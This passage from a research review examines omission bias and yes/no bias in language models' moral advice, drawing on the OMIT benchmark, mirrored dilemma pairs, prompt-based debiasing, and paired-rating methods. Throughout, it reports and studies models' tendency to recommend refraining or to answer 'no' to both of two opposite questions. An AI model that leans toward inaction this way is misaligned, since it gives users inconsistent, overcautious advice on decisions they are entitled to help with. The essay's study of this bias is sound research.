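A small penalty can therefore produce many no/no pairs in a set of close cases and hardly any in a set of easy ones. If *k* is 1, a scenario with a *v* of 0.5 gives a no/no pair, and one with a *v* of 4 gives a frame-consistent pair. The omission rate depends on the number of close scenarios as well as the size of the penalty. Researchers can use it to rank models that answered the same scenarios, but it does not measure how much harm a model would accept to avoid acting.

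A fixed penalty also cannot produce no/no pairs in some scenarios and yes/yes pairs in others. Grok 4.3 gave both at similar rates, which suggests random variation, or a preference that changes with the subject, more than a general preference.

The persona panel's selection reflects more than the length of the scenarios or the variety of harms in them. When Lee and colleagues instead chose the 218 longest scenarios, it made no reliable difference to the omission rate. Choosing the scenarios with the most kinds of harm raised the rate by 0.02 to 0.05 above that of a random sample, whereas the panel's selection raised it by 0.09 to 0.12.

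They also found that the omission rate rose with the number of different answer patterns among the five personas, and took this as further support for the panel. Part of that result may be circular, because only two of the four possible patterns are frame-consistent, so a scenario with three patterns must include a persona that answered no/no or yes/yes. The personas also all run on a language model, which may share the lean that the benchmark is meant to measure.

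### What else changes between the versions

A mirrored pair isolates the default only if nothing else relevant differs between its two versions, which is hard to achieve in a believable story. The friend's readiness to kill the deer is itself evidence that it should die, just as the hospital's booking is evidence in favour of the father's operation, and a driver who knows little about injured animals might reasonably defer to the friend. Stopping the friend also means overruling him, a social difficulty that is absent from the first version. A debtor who has scheduled a transfer has already decided to pay. A model could therefore answer "no" in the second version out of respect for someone's earlier decision.

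GPT-5's instructions dealt with part of this problem. The person about to act in the second version could not be the decision-maker's superior, because a model might then answer "no" out of obedience. But the instructions allowed a hospital ethics committee in that role, and its plan is better evidence about the right course than a friend's and probably better than many bosses'.

Evidence from a different kind of task suggests that models can treat a default as advice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on one-round games. In one game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource that loses value if the group takes too much. The prompt filled in a number for the model, which was free to change it. The researchers calculated how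 much more likely the model was to choose that number when it was filled in.

Models were more likely on average to choose a number when it was the default. This held for every number tested, even 26, which no sensible strategy for the game recommends. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was weaker when the prompt told the model to select whatever number it preferred, and in the resource game it was stronger when the prompt presented the number as the system's suggestion. The same model could follow a default closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The models were choosing numbers, and did so without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral dilemmas. But if a phrase such as "will proceed unless you stop them" can also act as a suggestion, some no/no pairs reflect deference to the plan already under way.

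Rewriting a dilemma can change a model's answer even when the default stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models judged both the original posts and edited copies. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This was little more than noise, since the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. The models could choose among five verdicts, which leaves more room for change than yes or no, but ambiguous cases were the least stable, and OMIT consists entirely of ambiguous cases.

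Other evidence is mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten dilemmas, each worded in two ways. Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by contrast, morally irrelevant changes to one insider-trading scenario moved the verdicts of Qwen3 235B by up to 48.7 percentage points, a comparatively modest effect among the models that engaged with the scenario. Ten dilemmas and one scenario are too few to show how much of OMIT's omission rate comes from rewording.

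As a control, researchers could reword each version without changing its default and count how often the answers flip. Only flips beyond that number could come from the default. They could also average over several wordings, as Scherrer and colleagues did by asking each MoralChoice question in six forms. Human checks of the pairs would help too. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas and found that all kept the original conflict. Lee and colleagues report no comparable check.

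Even a perfect rewrite would not rule out two other explanations. In every OMIT pair refraining is "no", so a model that favoured the word "no" would score the same as one that favoured inaction. A model can also answer "no" to both questions in a pair because it follows a moral rule, for example that nobody should take a decision about life and death into their own hands. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses the CNI questionnaire, which tries to separate such rules from inaction by estimating separately how far someone responds to consequences, follows moral norms, and prefers inaction for its own sake.

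Random rewording effects should produce yes/yes pairs as well as no/no pairs, so they cannot easily explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 39 no/no pairs to 1 yes/yes pair. Something pushes that model's answers toward "no". The question pairs alone are not enough to determine whether the cause is reluctance to act, deference to plans already under way, or a preference for the word "no" itself.

### Four attempts to remove the bias

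Lee and colleagues also tested whether a different prompt could reduce omission bias in the original eight models. They tried four prompts:

- **Step by step:** the model reasons before it answers.
- **Consider the opposite:** the model gives a tentative answer, makes the best case against it in one sentence, and then gives a final answer.
- **Imagine the reverse:** the model gives a tentative answer, imagines the same scenario with the default reversed, and then answers the original question.
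- **Principle first:** the model states its general moral position in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the verb in the question, and then applies it.

The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Prompt | Omission rate | Action rate | Frame-consistent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare yes or no | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| Consider the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
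| Imagine the reverse | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |
| Principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |

Reasoning step by step and stating a principle first both reduced omission bias on average, but the other two prompts made it worse. Asking a model to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled the omission rate, even though this seems the most obvious remedy because it describes the test itself. In Gemini 2.0 Flash the rate rose from 0.063 to 0.683, and Llama 3.1 8B answered no twice in 96% of scenarios.

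Lee and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps explains the difference. Both harmful prompts ask for a tentative answer at the start, and if that answer is "no", the model may use the remaining steps to justify it. The two helpful prompts postpone the answer until the model has weighed the case. This is plausible, but the prompts differ in other ways, and no experiment changed the order alone. The principle-first prompt also failed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the omission rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896.

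A fall in the omission rate is an improvement only if the no/no pairs become frame-consistent. If they become yes/yes pairs, in which the model recommends action both times, the model has exchanged one bias for the other. With the principle-first prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's omission rate fell from 0.110 to 0.014, but its action rate rose from 0.046 to 0.194. Its frame-consistent rate fell from 0.844 to 0.792, so the outcome it favoured changed with the framing more often than before.

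The same exchange happened on a smaller scale across all eight models. Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs that had been no/no under the plain prompt. When the models reasoned step by step, 270 of these pairs became frame-consistent, 174 stayed no/no and 73 became yes/yes. Moral principles came up about equally often in the reasoning for pairs that became frame-consistent (61%) and for those that overcorrected to yes/yes (62%).

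With step-by-step reasoning, the omission and action rates averaged over the eight models were almost equal, at 0.140 and 0.143. The overall lean toward inaction was gone, but the models still changed the outcome they favoured in 28% of scenarios. The average also combines models that leaned in opposite directions. Gemma 3 12B, which had leaned heavily toward refraining, now leaned toward acting (0.096 against 0.234), while GPT-4o mini still leaned toward refraining (0.271 against 0.065).

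These figures may be closer to what users see than the results for bare answers, because chatbots normally discuss a case when they give advice on it. On newer models, though, extra reasoning may change fewer verdicts. When Madur switched on the built-in reasoning mode of five recent models, their verdicts on 100 moral scenarios changed in only 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. Claude's reasoning was only about 33 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer, so longer reasoning might have changed more. His scenarios were also not mirrored pairs, so the verdicts that changed could have moved toward acting, toward refraining or toward neither.

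## Rating an action and its alternative separately

A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't show how close the decision was. When asked whether to kill a deer, a model that slightly prefers to let it live gives the same "no" as a model that is certain. Rating each option separately shows the difference. It also lets a model support refraining with a high number, just as it would support acting, instead of having to say "no".

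The test uses two separate conversations about the same case. In one, the model rates from 0 to 1 how confident it would be in recommending the action, and in the other it does the same for the alternative. The conversations have to be separate because a model that has just given the action 0.7 can give the alternative 0.3 to make the ratings add up to 1. A user who asks about only one course gets a rating without this adjustment.

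### The difference and the excess

If *a* is the rating for the action and *b* is the rating for the alternative, two figures summarise the pair:

- difference: *d* = *a* − *b*
- excess: *e* = *a* + *b* − 1

The difference estimates the model's stance, meaning how far it favours one course over the other. The excess shows whether the model tends to agree with whatever the question proposes (a positive excess) or to doubt it (a negative one).

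Suppose a user is wondering whether to confront a friend. One model rates confronting the friend at 0.8 and keeping quiet at 0.6, while another rates them at 0.4 and 0.2. Both models favour confronting the friend by 0.2, but the excess (the sum of the two ratings minus 1) is +0.4 for the first model and −0.4 for the second. A user who asks only about confronting the friend would find the first model encouraging and the second discouraging, despite their identical preference.

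If a model adds the same amount to every rating, that amount cancels out of the difference between the ratings of an action and its alternative. It can't cancel completely near the ends of the scale, because a rating of 0.95, for example, has little room to rise.

### When the two ratings should sum to one

An excess is an error only if the ratings ought to sum to one. They should if each rating is the probability that a course is the better of the only two options. Ratings of confidence in recommending each course need not sum to one. A user choosing between two badly paid jobs might reasonably get ratings of 0.2 and 0.3, because neither job deserves a confident recommendation. These ratings are consistent, even though the excess is −0.5.

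A third option has a similar effect. If the job-seeker can ask for another week, a model might give accepting now a 0.3 probability of being the best course, refusing 0.2 and waiting 0.5. The ratings for accepting and refusing then correctly sum to 0.5.

The prompt also has to make clear what "better" means. The job-seeker in the break-even example should take the new job, although it has only a 0.4 chance of turning out better. If the prompt asks which course will probably turn out better, the correct ratings are 0.4 for going and 0.6 for staying. If it asks which is the better decision today, they are close to 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to one, but the difference is −0.2 in the first pair and almost +1 in the second. A researcher could easily mistake −0.2 for excessive caution.

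Clearer instructions can remove some of this ambiguity. The prompts in *BeliefScope* (2026), which studies how evidence and pressure shift models' judgments, require the number to be the probability of the exact statement shown, with 0 defined as accepting its opposite. They also instruct the model not to rate how persuasive the evidence is.

### From the difference to a lean

The difference between the two ratings does not by itself show whether a model leans toward acting. Like a single "no", it can reflect either reluctance to act or a view that the deer should live. A mirrored pair can separate these two explanations.

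Suppose the difference in each version has two parts. One is a lean toward acting, *L*, which is the same in both versions. The other is a preference, *P*, for the outcome that acting brings about in the first version. In the second version acting prevents that outcome, so the preference counts against acting:

*d*₁ = *L* + *P*

*d*₂ = *L* − *P*

Adding the two equations isolates the lean, and subtracting them isolates the preference:

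- lean = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2
- outcome preference = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

The ratings in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| Version | Acting | Refraining | Difference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend waits for the word to kill the deer | 0.55 | 0.65 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| The friend will kill the deer unless stopped | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 | +0.10 |

The lean is (−0.10 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.30, and the outcome preference is (−0.10 + 0.50) / 2 = +0.20. The model favours a quick death for the deer, but it favours refraining more strongly, so refraining gets the higher rating in both versions. In OMIT this would probably be a no/no pair, which would not show that the model preferred the quick death. The formulas use only differences between ratings, so they work even on a scale where the ratings don't have to sum to one.

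The formula assumes that the lean and the preference add together, but this assumption fails near the limits of the scale. If the true preference were 0.90 and the true lean −0.30, the second difference would have to be −1.20, but ratings between 0 and 1 cannot produce a difference below −1. The formula would then give a lean of −0.20 and understate the model's reluctance. It also counts any reluctance to overrule the friend as part of the lean.

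### A graded scale for moral dilemmas

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used paired ratings to check yes-or-no answers. He tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The main results cover 18 moral dilemmas. He typically asked a model to rate how morally acceptable an option is, from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable), and collected each rating in a new conversation.

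Huang varied four features of the question, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 forms:

- the scale, from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100;
- the wording, which asks what is acceptable, what is right or what someone should do;
- the direction, with approval at the top or the bottom of the scale;
- the course that the model rates.

He rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1 and subtracted the average rating of one course from that of the other. The resulting stance runs from −1 to +1.

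Supposedly equivalent forms gave somewhat different stances. After Huang removed random variation, the typical spread across forms was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the model and setting, with a median of 0.14. This spread is small compared with the range of stances across dilemmas, which was at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units in every configuration, but large compared with a modest lean. If each difference in a mirrored pair had an independent error of 0.14, the lean would have a typical error of about 0.10, so a researcher who used one form and one pair could not detect a lean of 0.05.

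Repeating a question would not help much, because models gave the same rating every time to 40% of the questions Huang repeated, and random variation typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variance between forms of a question. The choice among "acceptable", "right" and "should" mattered most, and the choice between a 10-point and a 100-point scale made little difference. Some of the variation between wordings is probably not inconsistency, since a course of action can be acceptable without being what someone should do. The "should" wording is the closest to a request for advice.

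The ratings also agreed well with the models' descriptions, in their own words, of what they would do. The median correlation across the dilemmas was 0.87.

None of this measures a lean toward acting or refraining. One end of Huang's scale is the course that cost-benefit reasoning favours, such as breaking a rule for the greater good, and the other is the course that follows a moral rule. He assigned these ends regardless of which course requires action, so a positive stance can mean acting in one dilemma and refraining in another. But his set has action and omission versions of several dilemmas, including ones about a ransom and an assisted suicide. If both versions have the same outcomes, a researcher could apply the lean formula to his ratings.

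### Ratings of a claim and its opposite

In 2026, several research groups tested whether models' ratings of a claim and its opposite sum to one, as they should when the two cover every possibility. The claims were about facts, text labels and forecasts. None concerned advice, so the tests show how models use rating scales but not whether models favour acting.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, such as a pair of sentences whose relation the model had to classify. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they used the probability that its first word would be "yes", and they also asked it to state a probability.

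| Model and method | Average distance from one | Average excess | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen rejects statements far too often when judged by the first word of its answer, and in 196 of the 480 pairs it rejects both a statement and its opposite. Its stated probabilities lean slightly too far towards agreement. Too much agreement or rejection can therefore come from the measurement method as much as from the model, so a study of advice would have to report which method it used.

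Jev's errors were largest when it was least sure. The sums of its paired ratings differed from 1 by 0.142 on average when its rating of the label was near 0.5, and by 0.018 when that rating was near 0 or 1. If models that give advice behave similarly, the excess will be largest in close calls, when users have most reason to ask. Adding options increased the error. When Jev rated the three labels separately, the ratings summed to 1.14 on average, so a model that rates accepting a job, refusing it and waiting a week in three conversations might overrate all of them.

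Small models' paired ratings can be much further from summing to 1. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) studied simulated discussions in which each participant, played by a language model, rates a claim after seeing its neighbours' ratings. They had Qwen3-4B rate the claim in 2,304 situations from such a discussion, then rate the opposite claim in a reworded version of each. The paired ratings summed to 1.18 on average.

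On 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations, the average excess was almost the same, at 0.19, but the average distance from one was 0.33. The two figures differ because some pairs summed to far less than one, which offset the pairs that summed to more when the excess was averaged. The excess also varied with the fact-checkers' verdict, averaging 0.35 for claims they had supported and 0.02 for claims they had refuted. A researcher therefore cannot correct a model by subtracting a fixed amount from each rating.

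Some of those real claims were hard to negate exactly, so Imel and Qi also invented 24 cases with only two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B still failed on these cases. Their errors were two to ten times as large as the changes caused by rewording a claim without altering its meaning. But when the evidence was visible, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs summed to exactly one. Reminding the models that the two outcomes were complementary improved Gemma's consistency but made Qwen's worse when Qwen had no evidence.

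Imel and Qi also tried a simple repair, which averages the rating of a claim with one minus the rating of its opposite:

(*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2 = (1 + *d*) / 2

This keeps the difference between the two ratings and removes the excess. For a given pair of ratings, it lowers the squared error, averaged over the two wordings, by *e*²/4. The result can still be less accurate than the better of the two original ratings. It also doesn't correct any reluctance to act, because that reluctance is part of the difference. With the invented ratings for the deer, the repaired ratings for acting are 0.45 and 0.25, both still below one half.

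In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, most of them much larger. They showed each model 60 days of a share's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, such as a return within a certain range. They then calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning, per unit staked, by betting against the model's probabilities. When the only bets are on a claim and its opposite, this guaranteed win is half the size of the excess over 1. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65, a bettor can sell it a bet on each for 1.20 in total, pay out 1 whatever happens and keep 0.20, or 0.10 per bet.

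The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A single pair with an excess of about 0.4 would give a profit of 0.199. Coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Newer models were not always more coherent, since GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest profit of the 15 models, which included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

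Andrews and Sarkar tested what made GPT-OSS-120B's answers more or less incoherent. Incoherence fell when one prompt asked about both an event and its opposite, and almost disappeared when one prompt asked about all 14 events. It rose when the user added an irrelevant remark, about tenfold for some remarks. The largest increases came when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. People seeking advice often make such remarks, and they seldom ask about an action and its alternative in a balanced way.

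Some evidence is more favourable to language models. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) gave GPT-5 a task that people had already completed. The model's ratings of events and their opposites summed almost perfectly to one. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models what percentages they associated with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". The percentages for opposite words did not quite sum to 100, but they came closer than people's did.

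### Stated confidence and the choice that follows

Even perfectly consistent ratings would reveal little about advice if a model's recommendations did not follow them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this link on exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. The researchers told the models the penalty, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least:

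λ / (1 + λ)

This is the break-even threshold when the gain is 1 and the loss is λ. The model should be at least 91% confident at a penalty of 10, and at least 99% confident at a penalty of 100.

The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, their choices matched the rule, applied to their own stated confidence, 12% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 0.67, well below the threshold, but its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule on the models' behalf, every model scored better.

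A high match is not always a good sign, because a model that states 99% confidence in every answer can answer every question without breaking the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest match, 62%, but its average stated confidence of 0.85 was far above its accuracy. Still, these models clearly leaned toward proceeding when declining would have been better.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer link between models' confidence and their choices. Four models, including GPT-4o, first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. They then saw the same questions with an extra option to decline. Their earlier confidence strongly predicted which questions they declined, even after the researchers accounted for difficulty. The confidence they stated in words also helped predict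 declining, beyond the probabilities they assigned to the answers. The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A model may use its confidence to choose which questions to decline without using the stakes to work out how many it should decline. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. In another part of the experiment, they gave the models an explicit confidence threshold, and the models used it. For advice, this suggests telling the model how confident it must be instead of expecting it to work that out from the possible gain and loss, but neither group tested this on personal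 decisions.

A model can also have the relevant information and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b had to find a key and open a door in a small maze. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs and preferences, then used them to calculate how much value its moves lost compared with the best available move. The loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned. These figures are rough because the estimated preferences predicted only 29% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

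Medical decisions come closer to advice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability helped to predict the true diagnosis, so the stated probabilities left out some of the information the models had used. The effect was small for the strongest models.

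Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, including how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease and whether a doctor should test for it. They did the same for 500 situations from a party game about hidden roles and 500 forecasts of social science experiments. They used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for its belief about each case, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

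Some questions expressed the same threshold in different ways. In one, the model was to recommend the test if the probability of disease exceeded one third. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, which implies the same threshold. Capable models treated such instructions much alike, while weaker ones could apply a different threshold to each.

This method could also measure whether a model favours acting or holding back. If the correct threshold is one third but a model recommends the test only when it puts the probability at one half or more, it is too cautious. In the break-even rule, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, that corresponds to a penalty *k* of 0.5 for acting. But in Smolin and Wilder's questions a patient who gets no recommendation stays untested, so this caution might equally reflect a bias against unnecessary tests or a bias against acting.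 Repeating the questions for a clinic that will test the patient tomorrow unless the doctor cancels would separate the two explanations.

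## How models compare with people, and where the difference comes from

People show omission bias too, so a model that favours refraining might only be reproducing a human habit. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by putting the same questions to people and models. Their paper is the published version of the study whose paired scenarios OMIT extends. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which were released in 2023 and 2024. Lee and colleagues, and separately Huang, have since tested newer models on moral dilemmas, but neither study recruited people for comparison.

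### The same dilemmas for models and people

In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 problems. Nine were collective-action problems, which set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, including stories about a ransom, a lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant. Huang later reused these dilemmas and traces them to a set about historical events. The models answered both as advisers and as stand-ins for a research participant.

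The models were more altruistic than people in the collective-action problems. In the moral dilemmas they usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this preference held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This counts against the idea that the models were simply following moral rules, because rule-following models would have recommended acting when a rule required it.

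### Changing the question and changing the default

Cheung and colleagues preregistered their second and third studies. The second tested 474 people on reworded dilemmas. The third tested 491 people on everyday problems adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the findings with the example of a roommate who needs help during an important call. The table extends that example to four questions.

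| Situation | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Refrain: stay on the call |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | Act: leave and help |
| You are with your roommate, and the call is about to start | Do you leave to join the call? | Refrain: stay and help |
| You are with your roommate, and the call is about to start | Do you stay and help rather than join the call? | Act: leave for the call |

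A model that answers "no" to both questions about the same situation contradicts itself, since it advises both staying on the call and leaving it. This is yes–no bias, which Cheung and colleagues found in models' moral advice while looking for omission bias. A model with omission bias answers both questions consistently, but its advice changes with the situation. It advises staying on the call if the call has started, and staying with the roommate if it hasn't.

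In the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models. A consistent adviser would show no gap, because every "yes" to one question would go with a "no" to its opposite. A gap of 33.7 points means that the model gave the same answer to both questions in at least a third of the pairs. GPT-4o was an exception to the preference for "no", according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheung and colleagues.

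The clearest figures on omission bias come from questions about helping others. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it required none.

These percentages can replace the ratings in the lean formula. When helping requires action, the models act about as often as they refrain, so the difference is 0. When helping requires no action, they act only 0.75% of the time, so the difference is 0.0075 − 0.9925 = −0.985. On a scale from −1 to +1, this gives:

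- lean toward acting: (0 − 0.985) / 2 ≈ −0.49
- preference for helping: (0 + 0.985) / 2 ≈ +0.49

By the same calculation, people have almost no preference for helping or for refraining, whereas the models favour both about equally. When helping requires action, the models' two preferences cancel out, so a study that asked only about active help would have found almost no difference between models and people. When helping requires refraining, the preferences reinforce each other.

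### Why a mild preference can look extreme

Among people, a 50% rate can arise because half are sure they would help and half are sure they wouldn't. A model's rate comes from one program answering repeatedly. If the program nearly always chooses the option it slightly favours, a mild preference produces a rate close to 0% or 100%.

Huang's later work shows how large this effect could be. He fitted a curve to the answers of ten newer models that relates a model's stance to its choices. Without any pull from the form of the question, the curve is:

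chance of choosing a course = 1 / (1 + exp(−stance / *s*))

The number *s* measures how gradually the model switches from one course to the other as its stance changes. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across Huang's fits. A model with a mild stance of 0.1 would choose the favoured course about 97% of the time at the lowest *s* and about 53% of the time at the highest.

The 99.25% figure therefore doesn't prove that the models penalise acting more than people do. The models may apply a similar penalty more uniformly. Asking both models and people to rate each option separately would help to distinguish these possibilities. Decisiveness can also magnify a small bias toward "no", but it can't create one, so it doesn't explain why most of the models had that bias and people hardly did.

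### Before and after chatbot training

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the two biases. The first had only learned to predict text. The second was the chatbot Meta made from it through post-training. The third, Centaur, was further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two versions did not.

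Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from training models to be chatbots. Maier told Dolan, more firmly, that this training "induced" them.

All three versions in the comparison began with the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining text or network design can't explain the result. Centaur shows that further training doesn't always produce the biases, which suggests that the content of that training matters.

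But the text predictor's lack of bias is hard to interpret. It was not trained to give advice, so it could be answering partly at random, and random answers would also show no bias. Evidence that it favoured sensible outcomes in clear cases would help to rule this out. Centaur has learned to answer such questions, but from people, who show little yes–no bias themselves.

Prompt format is a further difficulty, because chatbot prompts normally include markers showing where the user's message begins and ends, while prompts for text predictors do not. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) ran into this problem when testing whether OLMo-3, an open model, chooses differently when acting than when judging. Before post-training, the model assigned 0.041 more probability to the option that broke a moral rule when acting than when judging. More than half of that gap (0.024) remained in matched scenarios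 without pressure to break the rule, so addressing the model as "you" seems to have shifted its answers. The paper therefore does not treat the result as a validated comparison with the finished chatbot.

Results from a single model family also can't show how general the effect is. In OMIT, the larger Llama 3.1 chatbot's omission rate was less than a quarter of the smaller one's. Both had been through post-training, so post-training alone does not determine how strong the bias will be. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to measure omission bias at successive stages of training.

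### Evidence that pretraining matters too

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a different method and attribute a larger role to pretraining. They trained two text predictors, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example instructions and answers and, separately, on the other model's set. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points, then measured 32 biases, including status quo bias.

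Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same examples, which suggests that the examples were not the main source of bias. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

This and the Llama 3.1 result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Itzhak and colleagues also measured belief bias, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Before the extra training, both models scored close to zero on this bias for valid arguments. Afterwards, the bias was visible in both models but in opposite directions, with T5 scoring 0.50 and OLMo scoring −0.32.

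Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves hidden tendencies that later training brings out or modifies. On that view, the fourth study shows when Llama's biases appeared but not where they came from. Their own study used older, mostly small models and compared overall patterns across many biases, so a particular bias, such as a preference for "no", could still come mainly from post-training.

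To settle the question for omission bias, researchers could swap training examples between models in this way and test the resulting models with mirrored pairs.

### Which part of post-training could do it

Cheung and colleagues' comparison tested all the steps of post-training together, so it doesn't show which one is responsible. Maier blames the reliance on people's ratings of answers, which he considers insufficient to detect such biases. The bias could arise even if raters don't prefer caution. If raters judge one conversation at a time, one may find "no, don't leave the call" sensible and another may find "no, don't stay on the call" sensible. Neither sees the contradiction, so their ratings don't discourage it.

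Raters who reward caution could also teach a model to recommend refraining, but the evidence for this is limited. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration during training. The positions changed most while the models were learning from example answers. Later training on preferences between answers changed them little, and on the three topics reported it made the models somewhat less neutral. The preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same positions, so the models had little to learn from the choice between them. Preference training did change the models' positions when it used a set of answers built to differ more sharply. Raters could therefore teach caution, but only if the answers they compare differ in how cautious they are.

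The example answers may be a more direct source. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on conversations between users and GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. When they used examples of practical tasks instead, the neutral share rose by only 0.01. The researchers suspect that the model was copying GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals. If so, one chatbot's caution can pass to another without any rater asking for it. But a neutral answer is not a recommendation to refrain, and nobody has shown that a model trained to be neutral or to refuse will favour "no" when it has to choose.

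Part of the lean could come from the yes-or-no format rather than from any attitude to action. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no questions with versions of the same questions that offered two neutral options, A and B. In English, the yes-or-no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the researchers reversed the question, so that "no" meant the opposite, "no" still became more common in all but one model. The preference for "no" is therefore not limited to moral advice.

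Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that models tend to answer "no" to a factual question when they don't know the answer, and that offering an "I don't know" option generally reduces this. A model with no clear view of a moral dilemma might fall back on "no" in the same way. But step-by-step reasoning tended to strengthen the preference for "no" in their tests, whereas in OMIT it reduced the number of no/no pairs. The preference may therefore have different causes in factual questions and moral dilemmas, and a fix for one might not work for the other.

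### Newer models and practical advice

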